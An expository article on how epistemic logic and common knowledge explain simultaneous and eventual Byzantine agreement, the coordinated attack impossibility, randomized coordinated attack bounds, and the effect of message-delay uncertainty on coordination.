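# Knowledge and common knowledge in distributed agreement: simultaneous and eventual Byzantine agreement

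## What is distributed agreement, and when does a process know something?

Distributed agreement is the problem of getting several computers to settle on one value even though some of them may fail. Each participant, or process, starts with its own value, exchanges messages with the others and at some point decides. All the processes that work correctly must decide on the same value. Computer scientists often call the problem consensus, as in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1984). Its other name, Byzantine agreement, comes from a story in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982, reprinted 2019). Generals of the Byzantine army are camped around an enemy city and must agree on a plan. They can communicate only by messenger, and traitors among them try to confuse the rest. The name is also used for problems where the failures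 are much milder than treachery.

Copies of a database on different machines need this kind of agreement to stay consistent. Some applications also need the processes to act at the same moment. Van der Meyden (2025), in *Optimal Simultaneous Byzantine Agreement, Common Knowledge and Limited Information Exchange*, mentions the fair release of stock market information and the control of actuators in an airplane.

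Since the 1980s, researchers have analysed distributed agreement with epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge. A process must choose its actions using only its own initial value and the messages it receives. Protocol designers therefore tend to reason about what processes know, even without the formal logic. For example, they might say that once a sender receives an acknowledgement, it knows that the packet arrived and can discard its copy. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) defined exactly what it means for a process to know something. Researchers can use this definition to work out what a process has to know before it may decide, and how early any protocol could provide that knowledge.

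### Processes, rounds and failures

The standard model has n processes, with a two-way link between every pair. The processes share a clock that starts at time 0 and advances in steps of one. They communicate in rounds, and round m takes place between time m−1 and time m. In each round, a process first acts and sends messages based on what it has recorded so far, then receives the messages that the others sent it in that round. Such a system is synchronous. A message arrives in the round in which it was sent or not at all, so a process learns something when a message it was due does not arrive.

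Each process starts with the value 0 or 1, and one process's value carries no information about another's. A protocol is a rule that determines which messages a process sends and whether it decides in every state it can be in. The protocols here are deterministic, meaning they involve no random choices.

At most t of the n processes are faulty. The protocol may use the numbers n and t, but at the start no process knows which of the others are faulty. What a faulty process can do depends on the failure model:

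- With crash failures, a faulty process stops for good. In the round in which it stops, some of its messages may still go out.
- With omission failures, a faulty process follows the protocol but some messages do not get through. These can be messages it sends (sending omissions), messages that others send to it (receiving omissions), or both (general omissions).
- With Byzantine failures, a faulty process may do anything. It can send false messages, tell different processes different things, or collude with other faulty processes.

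Suppose every process is supposed to send a message to every other process in each round, and in round 2 process 1's message reaches process 2 but not process 3. If failures are crashes, process 1 has stopped and will send nothing more. If they are sending omissions, process 1 is still the faulty process, but it may send to everyone in round 3 and omit a message again in round 7. If they are receiving omissions, process 3 is faulty. If they are general omissions, process 3 may be unable to tell whether process 1 failed to send the message or process 3 failed to receive it.

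Alpturer, Halpern and van der Meyden (2023), in *Optimal Eventual Byzantine Agreement Protocols with Omission Failures*, define a failure pattern as the set of nonfaulty processes together with a function F, where F(m, i, j) is 1 if a message from i to j in round m+1 arrives and 0 if it does not. In the sending-omission model, F(m, i, j) can be 0 only if i is faulty. The crash model also requires that if F(m, i, j) = 0 for even one receiver j, then F(m′, i, j′) = 0 for every later m′ and every receiver j′. Every crash pattern is therefore also a sending-omission pattern, so a protocol that tolerates sending omissions also tolerates crashes.

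A failure pattern covers a whole history, so a process that will crash in round 5 already counts as faulty at time 2.

### What the processes must achieve

The milder version of the problem is eventual Byzantine agreement (EBA). Alpturer and colleagues specify it by four conditions:

- Unique decision: a process that has decided one value does not later decide the other.
- Agreement: no two nonfaulty processes decide different values.
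- Validity: if a nonfaulty process decides v, then some process started with v.
- Termination: every nonfaulty process eventually decides.

Without validity the problem would be trivial, since all processes could always decide 0. *Unbeatable Consensus* (Castañeda, Gonczarowski and Moses, 2014) words the condition differently, requiring the correct processes to decide v if all processes start with v. The two conditions are equivalent when there are only two possible values and every correct process is guaranteed to decide. Byzantine failures call for another wording, because a faulty process can misreport its initial value. Lecture notes on distributed algorithms from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) require only that if all *nonfaulty* processes start with v, then v is the only value they may decide.

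A single crash can prevent a simple protocol from reaching agreement. Suppose three processes start with 0, 1 and 1, send each other their values in round 1, and then decide 0 if they have seen a 0 and 1 otherwise. If process 1, which has the 0, crashes after sending its value to process 2 but not to process 3, then process 2 decides 0 and process 3 decides 1. Process 3 cannot tell what value process 1 had or whether process 2 has received it. A second round would fix this run, because process 2 could pass the 0 on to process 3 before either decides.

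EBA allows one nonfaulty process to decide in round 2 and another in round 4. Under simultaneous Byzantine agreement (SBA), if one nonfaulty process decides v, all nonfaulty processes must decide v in the same round. The other conditions are the same, although van der Meyden drops termination to study protocols that exchange too little information to always reach a decision.

Both specifications place few constraints on faulty processes. In the crash model, for example, a process may decide 0 and then crash, while all the survivors decide 1. Castañeda and colleagues also study a stricter variant, uniform consensus, in which any two processes that decide must decide the same value, even if one of them crashes soon afterwards.

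### When a process knows a fact

A run is one complete history of the system from time 0 onwards. A point is one moment in one run, usually written (r, m) for time m of run r. At each point, every process has a local state containing everything it has recorded, which is normally the time, its initial value and the messages it has received. The system is the set of all runs that a given protocol can produce, one for each combination of initial values and failures that the model permits.

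Two points are indistinguishable to process i if i has the same local state at both. Process i knows a fact φ at a point, written Kᵢφ, if φ holds at every point of the system indistinguishable to i from that one. So i knows φ when its local state guarantees that φ is true.

Whether a process knows something therefore depends on which runs are possible, not only on the actual run. Suppose process 2 receives the message "my initial value is 0" from process 1. Under crash or omission failures, process 1 started with 0 in every run where process 2 receives this message, so process 2 knows that process 1 started with 0. If processes may lie, the system also contains runs in which process 1 started with 1 and sent the same message, so process 2 does not know this.

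Knowledge in this sense obeys the axioms of S5, a standard modal logic. A process knows only true things. If it knows φ and knows that φ implies ψ, it knows ψ. It also knows which facts it knows and which it does not.

For a group of processes there are several notions, which Halpern and Moses arranged by strength:

- Distributed knowledge, Dφ: someone who had the local states of all the members together would know φ. If one member knows ψ and another knows that ψ implies φ, the group has distributed knowledge of φ, even if no single member knows it.
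- Everyone knows, Eφ: each member of the group knows φ.
- E²φ: everyone knows that everyone knows φ. In general, Eᵏφ has "everyone knows that" k times in front of φ.
- Common knowledge, Cφ: Eᵏφ holds for every k ≥ 1.

Common knowledge of φ implies Eᵏφ for every k, each Eᵏ⁺¹φ implies Eᵏφ, and Eφ implies Dφ, which implies φ. If all processes read the same shared memory and base their knowledge on its contents, these levels of knowledge are equivalent, and whatever one process knows is common knowledge. When each process has its own memory and learns about the others only through messages, the levels are no longer equivalent.

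Halpern and Moses illustrate the gap between levels of knowledge with a puzzle about muddy children. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Both know that at least one child is muddy. But Alice does not know that Bob knows this, because if she were clean, he would see no mud. Their father announces, in front of both, that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. The first time, both answer no. Alice can tell from Bob's answer that he saw mud, which must be her own, and Bob reasons likewise, so the second time both answer yes. Without the announcement, they would keep answering no forever. Each child already knew what the father announced, but the announcement let each know that the other knew it too.

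### Common knowledge as reachability

An infinite list of conditions is awkward to check, but an equivalent definition uses only a graph. The nodes are the points of the system, and an edge labelled i joins two points whenever process i cannot distinguish them. Kᵢφ holds at a point exactly if φ holds at all its neighbours along edges labelled i (each point counts as its own neighbour). Eφ holds at a point if φ holds at every point within one step along any member's edge. By induction, Eᵏφ holds if φ holds at every point within k such steps.

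A fact is therefore common knowledge at a point exactly if it holds at every point that a finite chain of such steps can reach. Each step may use a different member of the group. At the starting point, process 1 may consider a second point possible, at which process 2 would consider a third point possible, and so on. The chain can reach a point that no process considers possible at the starting point. If φ is false there, φ is not common knowledge at the starting point.

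One chain to a counterexample is thus enough to refute common knowledge. Proving that common knowledge holds takes a different argument, which Halpern and Moses state as an induction rule. If every member of the group knows both φ and ψ at every point where φ holds, then ψ is common knowledge at all those points. This is because each step in the graph from a point where φ holds leads to a point where both φ and ψ hold, so the same is true of every later point on the chain.

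Distributed knowledge of φ, written Dφ, holds at a point in the same graph if φ is true at every point linked to it by an edge for each member of the group. There are usually far fewer such points than any one member's edges reach, so the group knows more in this sense than any one of its members does.

In agreement problems, the relevant group is the set of nonfaulty processes. Its membership changes from run to run, and a process may not know whether it belongs, so the definition of common knowledge must be adjusted.

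### One message that may not arrive

Suppose a system has two processes. Process 1 starts with 0 or 1, and process 2's initial value doesn't matter. In round 1, process 1 sends its value to process 2. The link may lose the message, and neither process sends anything after that. There are four runs: 0-delivered, 0-lost, 1-delivered and 1-lost. Let φ be the fact that process 1 started with 0, and consider the four points at time 1.

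Process 1 has its own value but no sign of what happened to the message, so it cannot distinguish 0-delivered from 0-lost, or 1-delivered from 1-lost. Process 2 recognises both runs in which the message arrived. If nothing arrived, it cannot distinguish 0-lost from 1-lost. Leaving out the edges from each point to itself, the graph is a single line:

0-delivered —(process 1)— 0-lost —(process 2)— 1-lost —(process 1)— 1-delivered

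φ is false at the two points where the value is 1, so nobody knows it there. The levels at the other two points are as follows.

| Run | Dφ | K₁φ | K₂φ | Eφ | E²φ | Cφ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-delivered | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| 0-lost | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |

In the run 0-delivered, both processes know φ, and process 2 knows that process 1 knows φ. But process 1 considers the run 0-lost possible, and in that run process 2 does not know φ. So K₁K₂φ is false, and therefore E²φ is too. In the graph, the nearest point at which φ is false is two steps away.

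Suppose that process 2, if it receives the message, sends an acknowledgement in round 2, which the link may also lose. When both messages arrive, process 1 knows that process 2 knows φ, and E²φ holds. However, process 2 cannot tell whether its acknowledgement arrived. If it did not, process 1 would consider it possible that the first message was lost, in which case process 2 would consider it possible that the value was 1. The chain to a counterexample now has three steps, so E³φ fails. A third message would add one more step, but the chain would still be finite. The coordinated attack problem presents the same difficulty for two generals who must attack together but can rely only on a messenger who may never arrive. Jim Gray formalized the problem in 1978, and *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026) describes it as the first distributed problem proved unsolvable.

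The effect is different if the system changes so that the link never loses a message. In the protocol without a reply, the points 0-lost and 1-lost then disappear, and so do the edges. At 0-delivered, each process considers only the actual point possible, so φ is common knowledge after a single message. Both processes have still recorded exactly what they recorded in the same run when the link could lose messages.

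### Knowledge ascribed from outside

Under these definitions, a process can know a fact without representing it, being aware of it or computing anything. An observer who can see the whole system ascribes the knowledge to the process based on its local state. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, call this an external, information-based notion of knowledge. It has consequences that would be absurd for people. Every fact true at all points of the system is common knowledge, however hard it is to prove, and a process knows everything that follows from what it knows.

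This definition of knowledge ignores how long a process would need to work out what it knows, which is useful in proofs of impossibility. If a process lacks the information for an action even under this definition, no amount of computing power will help it. But a process may also know, in this sense, that it is safe to decide when working that out would take impossibly long. Moses and Tuttle (1987), in *Programming Simultaneous Actions Using Common Knowledge*, found that this happens with general omissions. What a process knows also depends on what its local state retains. A process can forget what it knew if it discards old messages, but not if it keeps its complete history.

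A principle that Castañeda and colleagues call the knowledge of preconditions links this ascribed knowledge to behaviour. If φ must hold whenever process i performs some action, then i must *know* φ whenever it performs that action. In their example, a cash machine must know that the customer has money in the account before it dispenses any. The principle holds because a deterministic process does the same thing at every point at which it has the same local state. So if it performs the action at one point, it performs it at all the points it cannot distinguish from that one, and φ must hold at all of them, which is the definition of Kᵢφ. Under crash failures, for instance, a process may decide 0 only if it knows that some process started with 0.

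### Programs that test for knowledge

A knowledge-based program is one whose tests are statements about what a process knows. Moses and Tuttle give one for the distributed firing squad problem, in which outside signals may reach some processes at unpredictable times and all nonfaulty processes must then "fire" together. In every round, each process sends everything it has recorded to all the others, until it is common knowledge that some process received a signal. Then it fires. The program doesn't specify which messages must arrive or how many rounds to wait, because these differ from one failure model to another.

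A machine cannot run such a program directly. *Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols* (2025) compares the program to a specification. A programmer implements it by replacing each test for knowledge with a concrete test on the local state, such as "a 0 has arrived" or "the time is t+1". The concrete test must hold at exactly the points of the system where the knowledge test holds.

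This is circular, because what a process knows depends on the set of possible runs, which in turn depends on how the processes act on the results of the tests. An implementation therefore has to be correct for the system it generates. Fagin, Halpern, Moses and colleagues showed that a knowledge-based program may correspond to one system, several or none, and gave a condition that guarantees exactly one.

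Alpturer and colleagues separate a protocol into an information exchange, which determines what processes record and send, and a rule for decisions. In a full-information protocol, each process sends its whole local state to all the others in every round. Moses and Tuttle proved that no other protocol gives a process more information about the initial values and the failures. If a process cannot distinguish two combinations of inputs and failures under a full-information protocol, it cannot distinguish them under any other protocol. The proof is by induction on time. A process has the same local state in two runs of the full-information protocol only if it received the same messages in both, which means the senders had the same local states one round earlier. By the induction hypothesis, those senders could not distinguish the corresponding runs of the other protocol either, so they sent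 the same messages there as well.

The drawback is that in the naive form a process's local state can grow by a factor of n per round, because in each round it may add n−1 states as large as its own. With ten processes, that is a factor of 100,000 after five rounds. Van der Meyden's lecture slides, *Simultaneous Byzantine Agreement*, describe a more compact message for the crash and omission models, a graph that records the initial values and which messages arrived. After m rounds, its size is of the order of mn².

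### When one protocol is better than another

A protocol can be fast in some runs and slow in others, so a fair comparison of two protocols has to compare corresponding runs. Two runs of different protocols correspond if they have the same initial values and the same failure pattern. This definition makes sense for crashes and omissions, because one can describe those failures without mentioning the protocol. It is harder to apply when faulty processes can lie, because their behavior is harder to separate from the protocol they are subverting.

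Protocol P dominates protocol Q if no nonfaulty process decides later in a run of P than in the corresponding run of Q. P strictly dominates Q if, in addition, some nonfaulty process decides earlier in a run of P than in the corresponding run of Q. An optimum protocol dominates every other solution to the problem. An optimal protocol is one that no other solution strictly dominates.

An optimal protocol need not be optimum, because two protocols may each be faster in some runs. For example, one EBA protocol might let a process that starts with 0 decide 0 immediately, while another treats 1 the same way. The first is faster if all processes start with 0, and the second is faster if all start with 1. No protocol can match both in every run, because when the inputs are mixed it would have to let some processes decide 0 and others 1 at the outset. SBA has optimum protocols in the crash and omission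 models, but Moses and Tuttle showed that EBA has none, so an optimal protocol is the best one can hope for in EBA.

The meaning of "optimal" varies between the original papers. Halpern, Moses and Waarts introduced the distinction between optimum and optimal in their work on EBA. Alpturer and colleagues keep to it, as does van der Meyden. Moses and Tuttle had earlier used "optimal" as shorthand for "optimal in all runs", which means optimum. The longer phrase also appears in Dwork and Moses (1986), *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Byzantine Environment*. Castañeda and colleagues complain that authors use "optimal" too broadly and inconsistently, and prefer "unbeatable".

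| Property | Usual name | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Dominates every other solution | optimum | optimal in all runs (Dwork and Moses); optimal (Moses and Tuttle); all-case optimal (Castañeda and colleagues) |
| No other solution strictly dominates it | optimal | unbeatable (Castañeda and colleagues) |
| Never decides later than the lower bound for the worst run | worst-case optimal | |

The property in the last row is much weaker than the other two. The earliest consensus protocols satisfied it, although they took t+1 rounds in every run, even when nothing failed.

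Papers also differ in what they mean by "optimal". Castañeda and colleagues compare the decision times of all processes, including those that later crash, while Alpturer and colleagues count only the nonfaulty ones. In the recent work of Alpturer and colleagues and of van der Meyden, "optimal" is often relative to an information exchange. A protocol can be optimal among all those that send the same limited messages and still be slower than one whose processes send everything they have recorded.

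## Why does acting at the same time require common knowledge?

In the coordinated attack problem, two divisions of an army are camped on separate hilltops above a valley where the enemy waits. They will win if they attack at the same time, but the enemy will defeat either division if it attacks alone. In the version that Halpern and Moses analyse, the generals have no prior plan, and General A wants to arrange a joint attack for the next day. Neither general will attack without being sure that the other will too. They can communicate only by a messenger, who normally needs an hour to travel between the camps but may get lost in the dark or be caught by the enemy. Even if the messenger gets through every time that night, the generals can never attack.

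### Each acknowledgement adds one level

Suppose General A sends General B the message "Let's attack at dawn", and it arrives. B would not attack without the message, so A cannot safely attack until the messenger returns with B's acknowledgement. B knows this and will not attack until he is sure that the acknowledgement arrived. A therefore has to acknowledge the acknowledgement, and so on.

Let φ be the fact that A wants to attack at dawn. Each delivered message adds one level of knowledge about φ, and the general who sent the latest message always lacks the next level.

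| Messages delivered | New knowledge | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | K_B φ | K_A K_B φ |
| 2 | K_A K_B φ | K_B K_A K_B φ |
| 3 | K_B K_A K_B φ | K_A K_B K_A K_B φ |

No finite level of knowledge is enough for the generals to attack, although a finite level is enough for some other tasks. In the muddy children puzzle, if k children are muddy, they can work out their own state once Eᵏ holds for the fact that at least one child is muddy, while Eᵏ⁻¹ is not enough.

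We can prove this by counting delivered messages. Suppose some protocol lets the generals attack, and take a run in which they attack after the fewest possible deliveries. At least one message must arrive, because otherwise B would not know of a plan. Whoever sent the last message to arrive attacks without knowing that it arrived, and so would also attack if the messenger had got lost on that trip and on every later one. Since neither general ever attacks alone, the other would attack in that case as well. The generals would then attack after one fewer delivery, which contradicts the choice of run.

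### No attack without common knowledge

Halpern and Moses give a second proof, which uses knowledge and applies well beyond two generals. They show that any joint attack requires common knowledge of the attack, and that unreliable messages cannot create common knowledge.

For the first half, let ψ be the fact that both generals are attacking. Suppose ψ holds at one point, and A cannot distinguish that point from a second one. A follows a deterministic protocol, so A also attacks at the second point. The protocol is correct, so A never attacks alone, and B must be attacking there too. Therefore ψ holds at every point A considers possible, which means A knows ψ. The same reasoning applies to B. So both generals know ψ at every point where it holds, and by the induction rule for common knowledge, ψ is common knowledge there.

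The second half needs a definition of unreliable communication. Halpern and Moses use two conditions:

- At any time, it is possible that no further messages will arrive.
- If a process receives nothing for some period, it considers it possible that nobody else received anything in that period either.

Under these conditions, a fact can be common knowledge at time t only if it would also have been common knowledge at t had no messages arrived. To see why, take the last message that arrived before t, and let i be a group member other than its receiver. Process i has received nothing since, so it considers possible a run in which that message never arrived. If a fact is common knowledge in the actual run, i knows that it is, so the fact must also be common knowledge in the other run, which has fewer deliveries. Repeating this step leads to a run with no deliveries.

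The generals do not attack in a run without deliveries, so ψ is false throughout that run and is not common knowledge there. By the argument above, ψ is not common knowledge in any other run either. The first half of the proof then implies that the generals never attack.

Some facts can still become common knowledge under these conditions. If all processes can see the same clock, then at 5 o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is 5 o'clock, but this would happen even if no messages were sent. The second half of the proof requires only that what a process knows depends on its history and that it knows only true things, so it also covers less idealised notions of knowledge, such as when processes have limited computing power.

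The assumptions about planning and delivery are both essential. If the generals had agreed the day before to attack at dawn, and both could see the time, they would need no messages. If the messenger always took exactly one hour and never failed, one message would be enough. The proof also assumes that the generals follow deterministic rules and accept no risk of attacking alone.

### Knowing the preconditions of an action

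The first half of the proof is a special case of a general connection between knowledge and action. In *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, Moses (2016) bases this connection on the knowledge of preconditions principle: if a fact is necessary for a process's action, the process must know that fact when it acts.

One of Moses's examples has four processes in a line, each with a number. Process 1 must print the largest of the four numbers and nothing else. Its own number is 75, and it receives a message that process 2 has 100. Even if 100 is the largest, process 1 may not print it as long as process 3 might have 150. Whether process 1 knows the answer depends on the protocol. If each process waits for the number from its right and then passes on the larger of that number and its own, process 1 knows from the message "100" that 100 is the largest.

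Under another protocol, all processes start at time 0, messages take one time step, and a process forwards a number only if it is larger than any it has sent before. Process 1 receives 100 at time 1, but a larger number could still be on its way. If process 1 knows that no process is more than three links away, and nothing else has arrived by time 3, it knows that 100 is the largest.

For the principle to hold, Moses assumes only that the action is "conscious", which means that the process's local state completely determines whether it performs the action. The system as a whole need not be deterministic. A deterministic protocol makes all of a process's actions conscious if the process can act at every time step. In an asynchronous system, a process might get its turn in one run but not in another, even though its local state is the same in both, so the theorem as stated does not cover such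 systems. Moses mentions, without proof, that variants exist for them and for nondeterministic protocols.

Suppose that several processes must act simultaneously, so that none of them ever acts unless all the others act at the same time. Let ψ be a fact that is necessary for process 1's action. Process 2 acts only when process 1 does, so ψ is also necessary for process 2's action, and by the principle process 2 must know ψ when it acts. K₂ψ is therefore necessary for process 2's action, and so also for process 1's. By the same principle, process 1 must know K₂ψ when it acts, which makes K₁K₂ψ necessary too. We can repeat this argument for any number of steps, with the processes in any order, so ψ must be common knowledge whenever the group acts.

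This result is more general than the one about the attack, because ψ can be any precondition. For the generals, one precondition is that at least one message has arrived. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* uses this precondition in its version of the proof. The generals can never have common knowledge that a message has arrived, so they can never have common knowledge that they are attacking.

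In the firing squad problem, processes may fire only after an outside signal has reached at least one of them. If no process can fail, all of them must have common knowledge of the signal before they fire. They can also use this condition as a rule and fire as soon as it holds, as Moses and Tuttle's program does. They then fire together, because a fact becomes common knowledge to all members of a group at once. Halpern and Moses prove this from the fact that when something is common knowledge, every member knows that it is. If one member's local state had not changed when the fact became common knowledge, that member would have known a step earlier that it was common knowledge, so it would already have been common knowledge then. The rule is therefore safe, and since common knowledge is also necessary, no process could have fired earlier on the same information. When processes can fail, only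 the nonfaulty ones need to act together, and the condition for simultaneous Byzantine agreement takes this into account.

### Actions in a fixed order

Many tasks require actions to happen in order rather than simultaneously. Moses calls a sequence of actions ordered if each process acts only when the previous process in the sequence has already acted or is acting at the same time. Later processes need not act at all.

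Suppose that ψ is necessary for the first action and that ψ stays true once it is true. Process 1 must know ψ when it acts. Process 2 may act only if process 1 has acted, so process 2 must know that process 1 has acted, and therefore that process 1 knows ψ. Process 3 must know that process 2 knows that process 1 knows ψ, and so on. In general, process j can act only if KⱼKⱼ₋₁…K₁ψ holds. The proof assumes that the actions are conscious and that each process remembers having acted, which needs at most one extra bit in its local state.

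The chain of knowledge is finite here because the requirement goes in only one direction. Process 2 must know something about process 1, but process 1 need not know whether process 2 will act. An ordered version of the generals' problem is therefore easy to solve over the same unreliable link. Suppose B must not attack before A, but A may attack alone. A can then attack and send a message at the same time, and B attacks if the message arrives and stays in camp otherwise.

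Nested knowledge does not always ensure that processes act in the right order. If process 2 waits after it could have acted, process 3 may have the required nested knowledge and still act too early. The order is right if every process acts as soon as its own condition holds. No process could then act earlier with the same messages, so the theorem also shows how to design fast protocols.

Moses also describes the communication that such knowledge requires. Chandy and Misra showed that in an asynchronous system, processes can acquire nested knowledge of a new fact only through a chain of messages that passes through them in the right order. Ben Zvi and Moses found a different structure, the centipede, for systems with clocks and known limits on message delays. Clocks can also help a process know how long ago another acted. If Alice may act only when Bob acted at least five time steps earlier,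 she must know that five steps ago Bob already knew the precondition for his own action.

### Messages that get lost at random

The generals' task would be easier if they accepted a small risk. Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, consider a version in which A knows whether the enemy is prepared, and an attack can succeed only if the enemy is unprepared. The enemy is prepared with probability δ, and each messenger independently gets lost with probability ε. If the enemy is unprepared, A sends a message, and the generals acknowledge each other's messages until one gets lost. A successful joint attack has a payoff of 1, an unsuccessful attack has a payoff of −M, where M is large, and not attacking has a payoff of 0.

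If ε is small enough, the best rule is for A to attack whenever the enemy is unprepared and for B to attack after receiving at least one message. Both generals can ignore the later acknowledgements. If, for example, the enemy is prepared 20% of the time and 1% of messengers get lost, both generals attack with probability 0.8 × 0.99 = 79.2%, and A attacks alone with probability 0.8%. So the generals can coordinate with high probability without anything close to common knowledge. Halpern and Tuttle (1993), in *Knowledge, probability, and adversaries*, had already discussed probabilistic versions of the problem and several notions of approximate common knowledge that suffice for different kinds of approximate coordination.

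This solution assumes that the generals follow orders. If each pursues their own interests, the original problem returns. Suppose A has sent the message and received no reply. Either the message got lost or the reply did. The probability that the message got lost is 1/(2 − ε), slightly more than one half, so A would rather stay in camp if B attacks only after receiving a message. B can foresee this and will not attack after a single message. The same reasoning then applies to every further acknowledgement, so neither general ever attacks if messengers are reliable enough.

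Lederman (2017), in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, objects that such models predict that the generals will fail to coordinate even when coordinating would be rational. Lederman attributes this prediction to the models' assumption that the generals have common knowledge of their own rationality. This dispute matters less for processes, which normally just follow their protocol.

For distributed systems, the bigger limitation of the simple rule is that it works only on average, while designers usually want a guarantee that holds for every pattern of losses. If the one messenger lost is the first, A always attacks alone.

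### Coin flips and a random depth of knowledge

Flipping coins can help the processes against the worst pattern of losses only if the specification allows some probability of disagreement. If they must never disagree, the impossibility proof still applies, because the protocol is deterministic once the results of all coin flips are fixed.

Varghese and Lynch introduced such a specification in the 1990s, and *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack*, from 2026, examines it with a logic of knowledge and probability. There are n reliable processes, each with input 0 or 1, where 1 means that the process is willing to attack. They exchange messages for a fixed number R of synchronous rounds and then decide. An adversary chooses the inputs and which messages to drop, possibly all of them, but cannot see the coin flips. The protocol must satisfy three conditions:

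- If any process has input 0, every process decides 0.
- If all inputs are 1 and every message arrives, every process decides 1.
- Whatever the adversary chooses, the processes disagree with probability at most ε, which here no longer refers to lost messengers.

The first condition is stricter than the usual validity condition for consensus. It suits databases, where a transaction should not go ahead if any process wants to abort it (*Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems*, 2020).

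In Varghese and Lynch's algorithm, one process secretly picks a random number k between 1 and R, called the key, and includes it in its messages. Every process also tracks its information level, which starts at 0. A process reaches level 1 when it has heard from all the others, directly or through other processes. It reaches level 2 when it has heard that all the others have reached level 1, and so on. At the end, a process decides 1 if it knows that all inputs are 1 and its level is at least k. Otherwise it decides 0.

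If every message arrives, all processes gain one level per round and finish at level R, which is at least k, so they all decide 1 if all inputs are 1. If messages get lost, the final levels may differ by at most one, because a process reaches a level only after hearing that all the others have reached the level below. Suppose there are two processes, both with input 1. All messages arrive in the first three rounds, only process 1 receives a message in round 4, and nothing arrives after that. Process 1 finishes at level 4 and process 2 at level 3. If k is 3 or less, both decide 1, and if k is 5 or more, both decide 0. They disagree only if k is 4, which has probability 1/R. The adversary cannot deliberately cause this case without knowing the key.

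The 2026 analysis proves that these levels correspond exactly to levels of knowledge. Let φ describe the inputs of all processes. Process i finishes at level m ≥ 1 if and only if KᵢEᵐ⁻¹φ holds and KᵢEᵐφ does not. At level 1 the process knows all the inputs, at level 2 it knows that everyone knows them, and so on. A process therefore decides 1 if it knows the key k and KᵢEᵏ⁻¹ψ holds, where ψ is the fact that all inputs are 1. The algorithm requires a finite depth of knowledge that the adversary cannot predict, rather than common knowledge.

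### How small the risk can be

Varghese and Lynch proved that no protocol can guarantee a probability of disagreement below 1/(R+1), which is slightly less than the 1/R their algorithm achieves. The 2026 analysis raises the lower bound to 1/R, matching the algorithm.

The proof uses a chain of runs, each of which some process cannot distinguish from the next. We can start with the run in which all inputs are 1 and every message arrives, so every process decides 1 with probability 1. In the second run, all last-round messages are lost except those sent to process 1. Process 1 receives the same messages as before, so it still decides 1 with probability 1. Process 2 must then decide 1 with probability at least 1 − ε, because the two may disagree with probability at most ε. In the third run, the last-round messages to process 1 are lost too. Process 2 receives the same messages as in the second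 run, so it still decides 1 with probability at least 1 − ε.

At this point no messages arrive in the last round, and the guaranteed probability has fallen by ε. The same two steps, with the roles of processes 1 and 2 swapped, remove the previous round's messages and lower the probability by another ε. Once the messages of all R rounds have been removed, some process that has received nothing decides 1 with probability at least 1 − Rε. But this process cannot rule out that another process has input 0, so the first condition requires it to decide 0. Therefore 1 − Rε is at most 0, and ε is at least 1/R.

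The older bound was slightly weaker because its argument, in the version in *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems*, allows for a process that has not heard from everyone to decide 1 with probability up to ε. The first condition already rules this out, so the argument adds an unnecessary ε to the total, which accounts for the 1 in R + 1.

The proof in the 2026 analysis establishes the bound only for the adversary's best choice, although the theorem is worded as if it held in every execution. When every message arrives and all inputs are 1, for example, the processes never disagree. Under the bound, the worst-case risk falls slowly. Ten rounds leave a 10% chance of disagreement, and reducing it to 1% takes 100 rounds. The same chain shows why deterministic protocols fail. Without randomness, every probability along the chain is either 0 or 1, so the drop from 1 to 0 must happen in a single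 step, and in some run on the chain the processes are certain to disagree.

The bound changes if at least one message must get through in every round, a model also covered in the 2026 analysis. With two processes, each round has three possible outcomes, so the length of the chain of runs grows roughly as 3ᴿ instead of R. The lower bound on the probability of disagreement falls to c·3⁻ᴿ for some constant c. Varghese and Lynch's algorithm still works in this model with a risk of 1/R, but it may no longer be optimal.

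## What can be coordinated when message delays are uncertain?

The generals cannot gain common knowledge because any message may get lost. Halpern and Moses found that common knowledge can also be impossible when every message arrives, if the processes are even slightly uncertain about how long delivery takes.

### Each level of knowledge costs another ε

Suppose process 1 sends process 2 a single message at a time of its choosing. Both processes know that the message arrives either immediately or after exactly ε seconds. The message does not include the time it was sent. Let s be that time, and let φ be the fact that process 1 has sent the message.

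Process 2 knows φ as soon as the message arrives. Process 1 has to allow for a slow delivery, so K₁K₂φ holds only from time s + ε. Process 2 knows that process 1 has to wait ε seconds after sending the message, but not when the message was sent. The message may have arrived instantly, so process 2 has to wait ε seconds after the arrival to know that K₁K₂φ holds. The message may also have arrived as late as s + ε, so process 1 has to wait until s + 2ε to know that process 2 knows K₁K₂φ. In general, the formula with k copies of K₁K₂ in front of φ holds only from time s + kε. Common knowledge of φ would require all these formulas to hold at once, so it never arises.

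The graph of indistinguishable points shows the same thing. Let ε be one second, and write (a, b) for the run in which process 1 sends the message at time a and it arrives at time b. Suppose the actual run is (0, 1). At time 3, the graph contains this chain:

(0, 1) —(process 2)— (1, 1) —(process 1)— (1, 2) —(process 2)— (2, 2) —(process 1)— (2, 3) —(process 2)— (3, 3) —(process 1)— (3, 4) —(process 2)— (4, 4)

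In the last run, process 1 has not yet sent the message at time 3, so φ is false there. Waiting another second makes the chain to a counterexample two steps longer, but still finite. The size of ε doesn't matter, and Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1996) point out in *Common knowledge revisited* that even a nanosecond of uncertainty is enough to prevent common knowledge.

Slow delivery alone does not prevent common knowledge. If the message always took exactly ε seconds, φ would be common knowledge at time s + ε. The same is true if the two processes share a clock and the message states when process 1 sent it, because both then know at time s + ε that the message must have arrived, although process 1 never learns exactly when it did.

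Known limits on delays can produce common knowledge of a fact, but this may happen much later than the fact becomes known. *Causality, Knowledge and Coordination in Distributed Systems* (2011) gives an example in which two newspapers, the New York Times and El País, learn a secret after time t. In one version, both papers know the secret at t + 3, and each knows at t + 7 that the other knows it. The secret becomes common knowledge only at t + 9.

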